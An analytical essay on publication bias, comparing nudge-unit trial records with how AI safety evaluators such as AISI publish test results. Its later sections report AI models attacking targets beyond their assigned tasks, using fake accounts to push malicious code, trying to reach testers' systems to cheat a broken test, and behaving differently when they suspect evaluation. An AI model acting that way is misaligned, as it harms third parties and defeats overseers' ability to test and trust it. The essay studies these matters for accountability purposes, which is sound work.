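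The way the units found work probably helped as well. A unit that needs a success to win its next contract has a strong reason to find one, and these two mostly did not need one. BIT North America agreed with each city in advance how many trials they would run. Leaders of both units told DellaVigna and Linos that a further trial with the same partner rarely depended on the last result, and that the decision often came before the result. Consistent with this, partners whose first trial went well did not systematically run more trials.

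Null results were also easier to accept because they didn't mean that someone had wasted millions. Agencies were often already writing to people, and changing the wording cost almost nothing. Officials would find it harder to accept a null result for an expensive programme that a minister had launched in person.

These protections have limits. The audit covers only completed trials, so an agency that gets nervous about a trial can still abandon it before there is a result to publish. The commitment to release everything is OES's own policy and holds only as long as its parent agency allows it. OES survived the cuts of 2025, but stop-work orders elsewhere in the government kept some finished studies from the public.

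### BIT and the "public file drawer"

In Britain, BIT had less control over publication. Its staff wrote in 2018 that publishing a trial in an academic journal usually depended entirely on the approval of senior officials, who might see little reason to give it. Officials were particularly reluctant if publication meant handing over data, even with the names removed. Until 2014, BIT's own staff were civil servants with few resources for writing papers, and their colleagues were likely to see that work as a luxury. When academic partners supplied the resources, they and the officials could still disagree about timing, framing and conclusions.

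BIT's staff said they had always pressed for publication but had not always succeeded. They warned of a "public file drawer" of trials the public would never see, and said this would be a particular problem if officials selectively held back null results.

The warning is credible because it came from inside, but the staff described only what could happen and gave no example of a department blocking a null result. Officials may refuse permission to publish for ordinary reasons, such as worries about data protection or a lack of time. If they refused good and bad results equally often, the public would see fewer trials but would still get a fair picture of how well nudges work. But approving a paper takes effort, and officials may be more likely to make that effort for a success.

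BIT had reason to prefer positive results in its first two years, since a trial that found nothing did not count towards its tenfold return. Yet Collins (2025) recalls in *Pulling apart a classic nudge story* that BIT was at first the only behavioural team publishing its results, which is why its successes became the stories everyone told. One such story was that sweets and a personal message from the chief executive had tripled the rate of charitable giving. Openness can mislead if readers remember and repeat the successes while the weaker results stay in the back of a report.

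We don't know how much BIT left unpublished. It ran more than 400 trials in its first seven years, an average of nearly 60 a year, and its update for 2015–16 gave the results of 46. This suggests that BIT released a good share of its work. But BIT was growing, so it may have run far more than 60 trials that year. The comparison also can't show whether the unpublished trials had worse results.

Nobody appears to have analysed BIT's British trials as DellaVigna and Linos analysed its American ones. The North American office's full records are an encouraging sign of the wider organisation's habits. But that office opened in 2015, after BIT had left the British government, so its work tells us little about the years when BIT made its name with tax letters and loft insulation. A proper audit would need a list of every trial BIT started in Britain, including those it abandoned, along with the original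 plans and the results. If the unpublished trials had the same average effect as the published ones, the failure to publish them would be only a minor problem.

Around 2016, researchers suggested that BIT could nudge its partners by rewarding those that registered their plans, shared their data and published summaries of their results. The rewards would have given officials a reason to approve publication, but a department with an embarrassing result might still have withheld it.

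### What Sedley found in Whitehall

BIT's partners were not unusual. In 2015 the campaigning charity Sense about Science began an inquiry, led by the former Court of Appeal judge Sir Stephen Sedley, into delays in publishing government-commissioned research. Sedley (2016) reported in *Missing Evidence* that the government spent about £2.5 billion a year on research to guide policy, and that nobody could say how much of it had been published.

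The inquiry used freedom of information requests to ask 24 departments for lists of the studies they had carried out or commissioned. Only four provided a full list. Ten, including the Cabinet Office, where BIT had started, said it would cost too much to find out. The defence ministry's research laboratory estimated it might need up to 160 working days.

Sedley found no recent evidence that departments had suppressed research indefinitely, but good evidence that they had delayed it. Fiona Fox, who ran the Science Media Centre, told the inquiry about a 200-page report on mental health that came out late because two of its pages, about recession and depression, clashed with a major speech on the economy. In an older case, from 2007, the home secretary withheld research that did not support a plan to deny visas to couples if either partner was under 21. A Supreme Court judgment made this public.

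A delay can do as much harm as suppression if ministers make the decision in the meantime. Nicola Blackwood, who chaired the Commons science committee, told the inquiry that publishing research without the government's response could damage confidence if the research criticised a policy and had implications for public safety. This is a fair argument for a short delay with a stated reason, and Blackwood also wanted departments to explain their delays.

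Disorganisation seems to have caused most of the problem. In some departments only the officials who had commissioned a study knew that it existed, and when they changed jobs it became what Sedley called "ghost research". Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government drew the same conclusion in the title of *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*. But poor record-keeping probably hides null results more than successes, because people want to preserve a successful study, whereas nobody is likely to search the files for a letter that didn't work. Disorganisation also helps the occasional official who does want to hide something, because a department that can't list its studies can't show that it has published them all.

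The inquiry covered only research by outside bodies, so it would have excluded trials that BIT's staff ran as civil servants but included trials that departments bought from BIT after 2014. In this respect, BIT's move out of government strengthened the case for publishing its work.

Sedley recommended a central public register of all externally commissioned research, and contracts that committed departments to publishing promptly. Replying for the government a year later, Lord Young of Cookham told the House of Lords that departments could already publish their research in one place, the GOV.UK website (Hansard, 2017). This missed the point, because the website doesn't show what departments have chosen not to publish. Sedley had also heard from officials who couldn't find their own department's work.

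### The register that Britain has now

The government has since created something close to the register Sedley wanted, at least for evaluations. Departments must enter every planned, current and completed evaluation in a public Evaluation Registry, which holds more than 1,400 completed evaluations and over 400 that are planned or under way. They must register each evaluation within 12 weeks of approving it and before collecting data.

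*Transparency in Government Evaluation Research* sets out the rules. The academics Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink drafted this guidance for the government's Evaluation Task Force, and the government updated it in May 2026. A department needs to enter only a title, a short description, the type of evaluation and a likely publication date. That is enough for an outsider to notice when a report is overdue, which nobody could reliably do in 2016.

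The guidance is weaker than OES's policy in one important respect. Departments should finish, date and store their analysis plans before collecting or analysing data, but they need to publish them only where this is "proportionate". An unpublished plan can still help an analyst resist a manager who wants a more flattering method, which Blumenau and colleagues give as one purpose of such plans. But readers outside the department can't compare it with the report.

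The guidance gives a small evaluation of a low-cost policy as an example of when lighter rules would be enough. A reworded letter is that kind of policy, so most of BIT's classic trials would qualify for the lightest treatment. The case for this is reasonable, since a department shouldn't spend more on paperwork than on the trial. However, publishing a short plan costs very little, and OES does it for trials of letters and emails. The guidance also offers a useful middle option, in which a department emails its plan to the Evaluation Task Force so that somebody outside has a dated copy.

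Under the guidance, every statistical analysis plan should include a power calculation. If departments follow this, they should run fewer trials that are too small to learn from, and a null result will be harder to dismiss. But a register is useful only if someone uses it. You can't tell from the number of completed evaluations how many had null results, how many are late, or whether anyone has followed up with the departments responsible.

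### Do nudges work on average?

In 2022 psychologists argued publicly about whether nudges work. Mertens and colleagues combined the results of more than 200 published studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to medium. (A standard deviation measures how much people's outcomes vary, and lets researchers combine studies that measured different things.) Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a correction for publication bias. Their estimate was 0.04, with a margin of error that included zero, and they concluded that no evidence remained that nudges work on average.

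The nudge units' results suggest that both sides were partly right. For a yes-or-no outcome, a rise from 17.3% to 18.7% is also about 0.04 standard deviations. The two estimates match partly by luck, because the studies covered different nudges and other ways of converting the figures give larger answers. But an effect of this size can be indistinguishable from zero in a collection of small published studies and still be clearly above zero in trials on 23 million people. It may also be worth having if the government only has to reword a letter it was already going to send.

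The two attempts to correct the published record also produced different results. Maier and colleagues' correction removed about nine-tenths of the average effect in their studies, while DellaVigna and Linos's removed a little over half in theirs. The two teams used different methods on different sets of papers, and both had to guess at unpublished results. The units' average needed no such correction, which is the main advantage of keeping complete records.

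The effects of nudges also varied widely around the average. In the model that best fits the units' results, DellaVigna and Linos estimate that 78% of the trials came from a group with an average effect of 0.35 points, and the rest from a group averaging about 5 points. Nudges that changed the design of the choice itself, for example by asking people to make an active decision, averaged 7 points, but there were only 15 of them, and the researchers warn against concluding that the design caused the larger effect.

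The study also left out changes to defaults, which alter what happens if a person does nothing. The units had tried this only twice, in a single trial on 1.3 million people, and the gains were 9.4 and 11.2 points. The 1.4-point figure therefore fairly summarises what the units mostly did, which was to rewrite messages, but it probably understates what behavioural science can do when a government is willing to change the rules of a scheme.

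Later research has offered other reasons for the gap between academic and government trials. *Scaling Nudges* (2025), a reanalysis led by Silvia Saccardo and Hengchen Dai, found that nudges had smaller effects on people with little motivation to act than on people who were already moderately motivated. Effects were also smaller when researchers measured the outcome broadly. If a clinic texts its patients about a vaccine and counts only the vaccinations it gives, it may credit the text with vaccinations that would otherwise have happened at a pharmacy. Counting vaccinations given anywhere would show a smaller but more accurate gain.

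*Scaling Nudges* draws on 123 earlier trials and two large trials of Covid-19 vaccination messages, which together included about 337,000 people. Its explanation and selective publication can both be true, and the wide margin of error around the 70% figure is consistent with both. The explanation also means that a government could publish every null result and still mislead people if it chose outcomes that were too narrow.

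A full list of trials can't rule out selective reporting within a trial either. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, from 2024, re-examined the evidence from the same two American units, focusing on their research practices. DellaVigna and Linos had used the main outcome named in each trial's plan or report, but only some of the trials had a plan that predated the results. Without such a plan, the team could have picked the main outcome after seeing which one had improved. That is why OES's later practice of publishing a plan for every project matters as much as its promise to publish every result.

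## Which AI test results get published

A null result could embarrass a nudge unit, but AISI loses nothing directly when it finds that a model is bad at hacking, and the developer may even welcome the finding. An alarming result can drive away the developer's customers or delay a launch, but it makes the evaluators look useful.

Findings of bad behaviour by AI systems have already raised AISI's standing. Eastern Eye recalls that many people questioned the need for the institute when Sunak announced it in 2023. The tone of the debate changed after its tests found AI systems attempting cyber-attacks, creating fake identities and hiding what they had done. AISI seems to be winning over sceptics by exposing problems, whereas BIT did so by showing that its letters worked.

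### Who gains from publishing what

| | Publishing an alarming result | Withholding an alarming result | Publishing a null result | Withholding a null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Looks open; a powerful model may attract some buyers | Avoids bad publicity and gains time to fix flaws | Gets reassurance with a government's name on it | Little, unless the report would reveal commercial secrets |
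| Minister | Can show that the testers are worth their budget | Avoids pressure to act and a row with the developer | Can reassure the public and investors | Avoids blame if the model later does harm |
| Evaluator | Gains attention, recruits and a case for more money | Keeps the developer's goodwill | Gives outsiders a fuller record | Avoids the risk of a public all-clear that proves wrong |

Developers have more reason to resist reports on a model's safeguards and behaviour than reports on its abilities. OpenAI gave its GPT-6.2 Astra model the company's top risk rating for hacking, "Critical", when it launched the model in November 2026, and AISI's tests then supported the rating. That is awkward for OpenAI, but security companies will pay for a model that can break into a hardened network, and a government test is good evidence that it can. A report that a model's safeguards fail, or that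 it attacks people nobody asked it to attack, has no such benefit for the developer.

Ministers can often use one report in two ways. A UK government factsheet says that sharing AISI's evidence builds trust, promotes openness and highlights the institute's technical work. When the government announced AISI's first trends report, it stressed that testers now needed several hours to find a general way around a model's safety rules, compared with minutes for the previous generation, and called this roughly a 40-fold improvement. The same announcement said that testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they had tried. Both findings may be true, but they are also convenient for a government that promotes AI and pays for its testers, because they suggest that the industry is improving and that the country still needs AISI.

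Selective publication of nudge trials mostly pushed the average effect upwards, so researchers could try to correct for it. With AI tests, it could bias the published results in either direction. Models will look more dangerous than they are if evaluators leave out their null results, and safer if developers or ministers hold back alarming ones. An outsider who knows that some results are missing therefore can't tell which way to adjust.

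### What ten failures can prove

A model may try different things each time it attempts the same task, so evaluators run a test repeatedly and count the successes. Suppose a model tries ten times to break into a practice network and never succeeds. If its true success rate is 26% and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. So by the usual 95% standard, ten failures can't rule out a success rate of up to about 26%. With no successes in 100 runs, the limit falls to about 3%. For more than about 30 runs with no successes, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs.

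These limits matter more in security than they would for a tax letter. HMRC cared about the average result across many thousands of people, but an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. A model with a 26% success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model that fails ten times in the laboratory could therefore still be almost certain to succeed for a criminal who tries ten times, provided that a failed attempt doesn't alert anyone.

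AISI has often used about ten runs per test. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. With so few runs, a gap that large could easily be chance. The newer version also broke into a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. If an earlier model had failed this task ten times, its true success rate could still have been close to 30%, so the improvement might partly have been luck. The newer version was probably better, but either way the earlier null result did not hold for long.

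More runs don't help if they all share the same mistake. A poor prompt, for example, may lead to 100 failures that show little about what a skilled user could do with the model. AISI acknowledged this problem in its December 2026 report on how three OpenAI models did on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI cautioned the model might have succeeded with more time, a higher limit on how much text it could read and write, or different prompting.

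Sometimes a model fails a test because the test is broken. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has described a hacking test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. AISI found the fault because the model tried so hard to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. If the model had simply given up, its failure might have been recorded as a null result, which a careless reader would have taken as evidence that it lacked the skill.

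### A published null from a biology laboratory

Null results about dangerous abilities do get published. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reported one from a trial run by the research organisation Active Site. The trial tested whether AI models available in mid-2025 helped novices carry out practical laboratory work. The researchers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models.

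Together, the tasks resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

With so few successes, the trial could reliably have detected only a very large effect. By a standard power calculation, AI would have had to raise the completion rate from about 7% to about 22% to give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain this too. Hong and colleagues concluded that the models had not substantially increased completion of the whole procedure but may have given a modest benefit, and a developer could quote only the first half of that conclusion.

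The trial is still more informative than most tests of biological knowledge, because its participants had to do the work with their hands. Its null result was worth publishing even though it could not settle the question. But the result applies to models from mid-2025, and developers have since released far stronger ones. A null result for an AI model may be out of date by the time anyone publishes it, whereas HMRC's best sentence worked again a year later because taxpayers had not changed much.

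### Models that suspect a test

Tax debtors in a trial usually did not know that HMRC was comparing letters. AI models increasingly detect when they may be in a test, and one that does might behave better than it would in ordinary use or deliberately do worse at a dangerous task. Either response could produce a false null result, where the test misses a real problem.

The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. Those results may still be accurate, because a model can consider the possibility and reject it, or believe that it is in a test and behave as usual.

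Anthropic's own measure comes closer to showing whether suspicion changes behaviour. Its investigators look for signs of test awareness inside the model, and an AI judge scores each transcript. A high score means that awareness appeared to shape a real choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored high, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because readers can't adjust a safety result for an influence of unknown size and direction.

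AISI and Anthropic both found that an earlier model, Mythos 5, was the most aggressive of those they tested in simulations of a security incident. The uncertainty has already led them to disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation was better training, and the other was that newer models detected they were being tested. A press release that reported only the improvement would hide this disagreement.

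When a model suspects it is being tested, its bad behaviour is still more informative than its good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often told itself that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would hurt real people. The AISI team therefore recommended treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model believes it is in a simulation. Good behaviour by a suspicious model deserves less confidence, because a model that behaves well only when it is watched would produce the same result.

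### Security or convenience?

AISI has better reasons for secrecy than BIT had, and the danger of publishing hazardous methods is one of them. If AISI published its exact test questions, developers could train their models on them, as students might memorise a leaked exam. A report might also describe a flaw that the developer hasn't fixed yet.

These reasons justify hiding methods more often than results. AISI could usually say that it tested a model for biological risks in March, that the model gave worrying help, and that it is keeping the details secret. If publishing even that would be dangerous, delaying publication might be enough. An evaluator that conceals that a test took place has to show why revealing its date and subject would help an attacker, which will often be difficult.

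An outsider can also check whether the secrecy is even-handed. Real security concerns should apply about equally to flattering and unflattering reports that describe the same methods, and to foreign and domestic models, except where a domestic model is more capable or not yet public. It is also reassuring if the evaluator wrote its rule for withholding results before it saw them. None of these signs is conclusive. An alarming report usually contains more hazardous detail than a null one, so an honest evaluator may withhold alarming results more often.

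AISI's rule on publishing results leaves a lot to judgement. In its 2023 founding document for the institute, the UK government promised "publicly accountable evaluations", but said that tests for national security needed very sensitive knowledge. Within months, the AI Safety Institute (2024) set out a narrower policy, under which it would keep its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, subject to restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information.

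"Sensitive" could cover a recipe for a toxin or a finding that a minister would prefer not to discuss. AISI doesn't specify who chooses the portion to publish, or commit to disclosing how much it leaves out. OES, by contrast, promises to release every result. AISI does state that it doesn't aim to call any model "safe", which should discourage developers from treating a null result as certification that a model is safe.

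### What AISI has published

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) early publications revealed little about individual models. In 2024 it released headline results from tests on models that were already public, and said it had also tested a model before release and would share more "in due course". According to an undated article in Raconteur, AISI had published only two detailed evaluations, while its results for another 22 models were anonymised. It had tested those 22 with a total of 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards or perform illicit tasks. All 22 were vulnerable, but customers couldn't use this finding to choose between them because the models weren't named.

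The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pooled findings from more than 30 advanced systems that AISI had studied over two years. Pooling has some of the advantages of a full record, because weak and strong results both contribute to the same trend. But it also lets AISI choose which trends to show, and it protects companies from embarrassment, because readers can learn that safeguards are improving overall without learning whose are the worst.

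By 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) was publishing unfavourable findings about named models. On 28 September, its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new model attacked targets outside its assigned task more often than two of the company's earlier models. AISI had tested the model before its public release, with the filters that block such activity turned off, and had simulated every action so that nobody could be harmed. The report appeared four days after the news that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI. AISI would have been unlikely to publish it that week if it had been softening its findings to protect its access.

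The Zero Energy report of 1 December is a good check on AISI's candour, because the headline was dramatic and the test had flaws. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that its staff had not planted a way in, although they had in an earlier test. By the same arithmetic as for failures, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% under those conditions.

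The test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. AISI also disclosed that it had mistakenly given the models more access to internal systems than it intended. The models had no passwords, but in effect they started like an attacker who already had a foothold. The disclosure counts in AISI's favour, because few outsiders could have discovered the mistake and admitting it made the result less impressive. AISI plans to test starting with and without a foothold separately in the next version.

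According to Thesis9, AISI also described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable if it means that the models can probably do more than the test required. It is less convincing as a claim about breaking in from outside, because the models began partly inside. They might have been able to break in, but these runs didn't test that.

The public account of the results was simpler than the report. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) took its headline from a post by AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who said the models "blew through" the institute's toughest tests. The five hours refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost $50. The median time was 15.4 hours and the median cost was $168. Similarly, the most striking figures from BIT's tax letters had spread more widely than the conditions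 attached to them.

Timing affects who can use a result. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched the model about four days later, and the public report followed two weeks after that. OpenAI told the *Guardian* that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk hacking requests. The 18-day delay between the last test and the report was short for government research and gave OpenAI some time to act, but it meant that customers had the model before they could read what AISI had found.

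AISI's recent reports contain null results, mostly as background to alarming ones. Readers learned of GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy because two newer models succeeded. This resembles the academic nudge papers that reported two failed messages alongside one that worked. If all three models had failed, AISI might still have published the result, but it would have had much less to put in a headline. Nobody outside AISI can work out how many tests ended with every model failing.

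### When AISI's own test went wrong

In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had to decide whether to publish a failure of its own. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, used the open internet to target real people and organisations. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

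In the report, the institute accepted part of the blame. Its staff had chosen to allow internet access and had switched off the developers' filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task by the intended route. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the agents while they worked. AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider these risks as models became more capable.

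This is better evidence of openness than an alarming report about somebody else's model, though AISI would have had trouble keeping the incident quiet. It had to notify the software platform GitHub and other affected parties, and a suspicious member of the public had already examined some of the code. Anthropic and OpenAI had also reported incidents of their own. The failure was also a discovery, which the report calls "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". An error that produced a false null result would have given AISI no such discovery to report.

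Its null results are easy to misread. Of the seven models tested, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had nine affected runs out of 43 (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol had one out of 35, and the other five had none in 44 runs combined. But that is only about nine runs each, so the true rate for any one of those five could have been as high as 28%, which is above the rate observed for Mythos 5.

The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used, so a single bad run could make others more likely. The simple formula for a success rate doesn't allow for this.

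The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its most dangerous hacking tests after the incident. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) said the institute had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designed tests, and could resume most of its work. AISI also said it planned to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident. An outside review could establish whether AISI's account left out anything important, which an institute can't convincingly do for itself.

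### The American centre's record

The American centre began by publishing evaluations of American models, which it had tested jointly with its British counterpart. Its best-known evaluations since then have been of Chinese models.

| Published | Model | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | US |
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | US |
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | China |
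| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | China |
| 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | China |

The change may have come about because the Chinese developers released these models openly, so the centre could test them without an agreement and owed nobody confidentiality. But publication also had a political benefit. NIST titled its announcement of the 2025 evaluation *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The centre tested several American models for comparison, and they performed better. So it was able to publish results for American models when those results made a foreign competitor look worse.

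The findings about DeepSeek may still be right. AISI has also found that leading open models, including Chinese ones, are some months behind the best closed ones at hacking. But an American business learns much more about the weaknesses of a model it may never use than about those of the models it probably uses. The centre could partly address the suspicion of bias by publishing equally critical reports on American companies' open models, for which it also needs no permission.

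In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this to several people familiar with the matter. According to ABC News, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre that the Associated Press sent in the autumn.

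There is a plausible security case for the halt. By that summer, models could find serious flaws in software, and a detailed account of an unreleased model's abilities might help a foreign intelligence service decide which model to steal. But a complete halt would also stop the centre from publishing a bare result, a null result or a list of the models it had tested. An even-handed security rule would treat these differently from detailed accounts of what a model can do. Evaluations of Chinese models remain on NIST's website, but this doesn't prove a double standard, since leaving an old report online is different from publishing a new one.

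The rules for testing were also kept secret. By September the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government then reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director nonetheless declined to hand over key documents.

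Some of those documents may contain hazardous technical detail, but a framework also has to settle ordinary matters, such as which companies take part, how long a test may last and who sees the result. Publishing those terms would help an attacker very little, and it would let voters and rival companies check whether the government treats every developer alike. Keeping them secret therefore looks more like a matter of convenience than keeping AISI's test questions secret does.

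NIST has continued to measure AI. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in late July that the agency was launching an AI Technology Evaluation, which would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Keeping the data private makes it harder for developers to train for the test. If NIST publishes every grade, the platform could be more informative than a few hand-picked reports, because it would show which models did badly as well as which did well.

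### Safeguards the testers could borrow

OES's register of evaluations would be the easiest safeguard to copy. An AI version could list every test when it starts, with a code number for the model, the broad type of risk and a deadline for publishing something. The evaluator could replace the code number with the model's name once the model is released. If AISI then published three alarming reports, readers would know whether they came from five tests or 50. Developers might object that frequent updates would reveal their launch plans, so the evaluator could update the list every three months instead.

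A register would also show which tests are missing when a developer or government withholds access. An institute could record the test it had planned and note that it never received the model. Broad categories such as "cyber" and "biology" should be enough, since criminals might learn from a detailed list which dangers nobody was checking.

Fixing a plan in advance is harder. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time. An evaluator who stops after ten runs has a 60% chance of seeing no successes, while one who does 60 runs has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Someone who sees the early results and then decides when to stop can therefore influence the finding without falsifying anything. A plan that fixes the number of runs, the time limit and the definition of success would prevent this.

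Evaluators sometimes need to depart from their test plans. If a model nearly solves a task, a sensible evaluator will give it better tools and try again, and a plan that forbade this would miss more of what models can do. The evaluator could instead set a minimum effort for every model, report those results in full, and label anything it discovered afterwards as exploratory. It should not publish the plan before the test, because the text could end up in a model's training data, but it could deposit a dated copy with another public body, as British departments can already do with the Evaluation Task Force.

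Delayed release suits AI security testing better than it suited nudge units' trials of tax letters. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly give the company about 90 days to fix it before they publish. An AI evaluator could promise a result within a similar period and require a written reason for any extension. The deadline matters because an evaluator that promises to publish "in due course" can delay indefinitely. Some findings in biology may never be safe to publish in detail, because nobody can fix the hazard as a company fixes software. Even then, the evaluator could publish the date of the test and a short conclusion.

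For material that must stay secret, a confidential audit would come closest to DellaVigna and Linos's study of every trial by two nudge units. Auditors with security clearance could compare the complete list of tests with the public reports. They could then publish the number of tests, the proportion with alarming results and whether they judged the published tests a fair selection, without revealing how any attack worked. In Britain the National Audit Office could do this, though it would need to borrow people who understand AI testing. METR's planned review covers a single incident, so it would not show whether the published tests are a fair selection overall.

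The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new institution to accredit and fund evaluators, mainly because developers still run their own safety tests or choose the companies that run them. Such a body could also hold sealed plans and results from government testers. In the US, it would need a legal right to see them. The White House refused to give the Protect Democracy Project key documents despite a freedom of information law, a lawsuit and a signed agreement.

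## Whether findings changed policy or delayed regulation

Publishing a result doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. A city can learn that a new letter works and go back to the old one, and a developer can read AISI's list of flaws and launch its model unchanged. Some critics of nudge units make the more serious charge that small expert teams give governments an easy alternative to the taxes and laws that would do more good.

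### What 30 cities did after 73 trials

The best evidence on whether governments use the results of nudge trials comes from BIT's North American office. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that the office had run with 67 departments in 30 US cities. Starting in March 2021, they asked each department whether it still sent the letter, postcard or email from the trial, and requested a copy of the current version. The follow-up took a year and about four exchanges per department, but they got an answer for every trial.

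A trial counted as adopted if the department had used at least one of the tested nudges at any time afterwards, even if it had since stopped. By this fairly generous definition, the cities adopted a nudge from 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. Conditions favoured adoption. BIT's advice was free, city staff had helped to write the messages, and the cities' legal and communications teams had already cleared them. City staff also remembered the results correctly in 14 of the 15 cases where they described the findings years later.

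| Type of trial | Trials with adoption | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 4 of 16 | 25% |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Positive and significant effect | 10 of 33 | 30% |
| City staff from the trial had left | 5 of 27 | 19% |
| At least one was still in the department | 15 of 46 | 33% |
| New message, created for the trial | 6 of 52 | 12% |
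| Message the city was already sending | 14 of 21 | 67% |

The study reports results and staffing only as percentages. The counts in the table follow from those percentages, and each set of counts adds up to 20 adoptions.

Clearly successful trials were only five percentage points more likely than the others to lead to adoption. With so few trials, the margin of error on that gap is about 21 points either way, so the study can't show that evidence made no difference. Adoption also rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, though this too could be due to chance. Experts who forecast the results had expected a steeper rise, from 13% to 49%.

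The results did influence which message a city chose. Six of the adoptions followed trials of several nudges, and in five of those six the city picked the nudge that had worked best. Cities seem to have used the evidence more to choose between versions of a message than to decide whether to send one.

### Why an existing routine mattered more

The difference between messages the city was already sending and new ones was 55 points. The forecasters had expected a difference of 11 points, and even the government workers among them expected only 22.

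Suppose a city already sends monthly reminders about unpaid water bills. It has someone responsible for the letter, a budget for postage and a computer that prints it, so adopting better wording only means replacing a template. But if BIT and the city create a new postcard for a trial, nobody may be responsible for sending it again the next year. In the trials of new messages, low adoption came entirely from cities that sent nothing afterwards. Some of the messages they dropped had been very successful, including two that raised the outcome by more than 20 percentage points.

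DellaVigna and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap. If printing costs were the cause, the gap should have been smaller for emails, but it was almost the same. If the cause was that well-run cities both sent more letters and adopted more nudges, the gap should have shrunk when the researchers compared trials within the same city, but it didn't. Allowing for all the differences they could measure raised the gap slightly, to 60 points. Still, nobody assigned the existing letters at random, and a department that already writes to people about a problem may care more about it.

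The researchers also fitted a model in which an official combines an earlier belief about a nudge with the trial's result. The weight on the result is σ₀² ÷ (σ₀² + σₛ²), where σ₀ measures how uncertain the official was beforehand and σₛ is the trial's standard error. With their estimates for a typical trial, the weight is 0.053 ÷ (0.053 + 0.35), or about 0.13. An official who expected a gain of 0.4 points and saw a gain of 3 would raise the estimate only to about 0.7. That would be remarkably stubborn, but the low weight may reflect inertia rather than disbelief, because an official who fully believed the trial but had nobody to send the postcard would look the same in the data.

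City employees' answers suggest that inertia kept cities from adopting nudges that worked. The researchers surveyed staff from 25 trials in which a nudge had worked but the city hadn't adopted it, along with 45 other city policymakers. Both groups said it would help a great deal if decision-makers made adoption a priority. Of seven options for increasing adoption, they rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as the least helpful.

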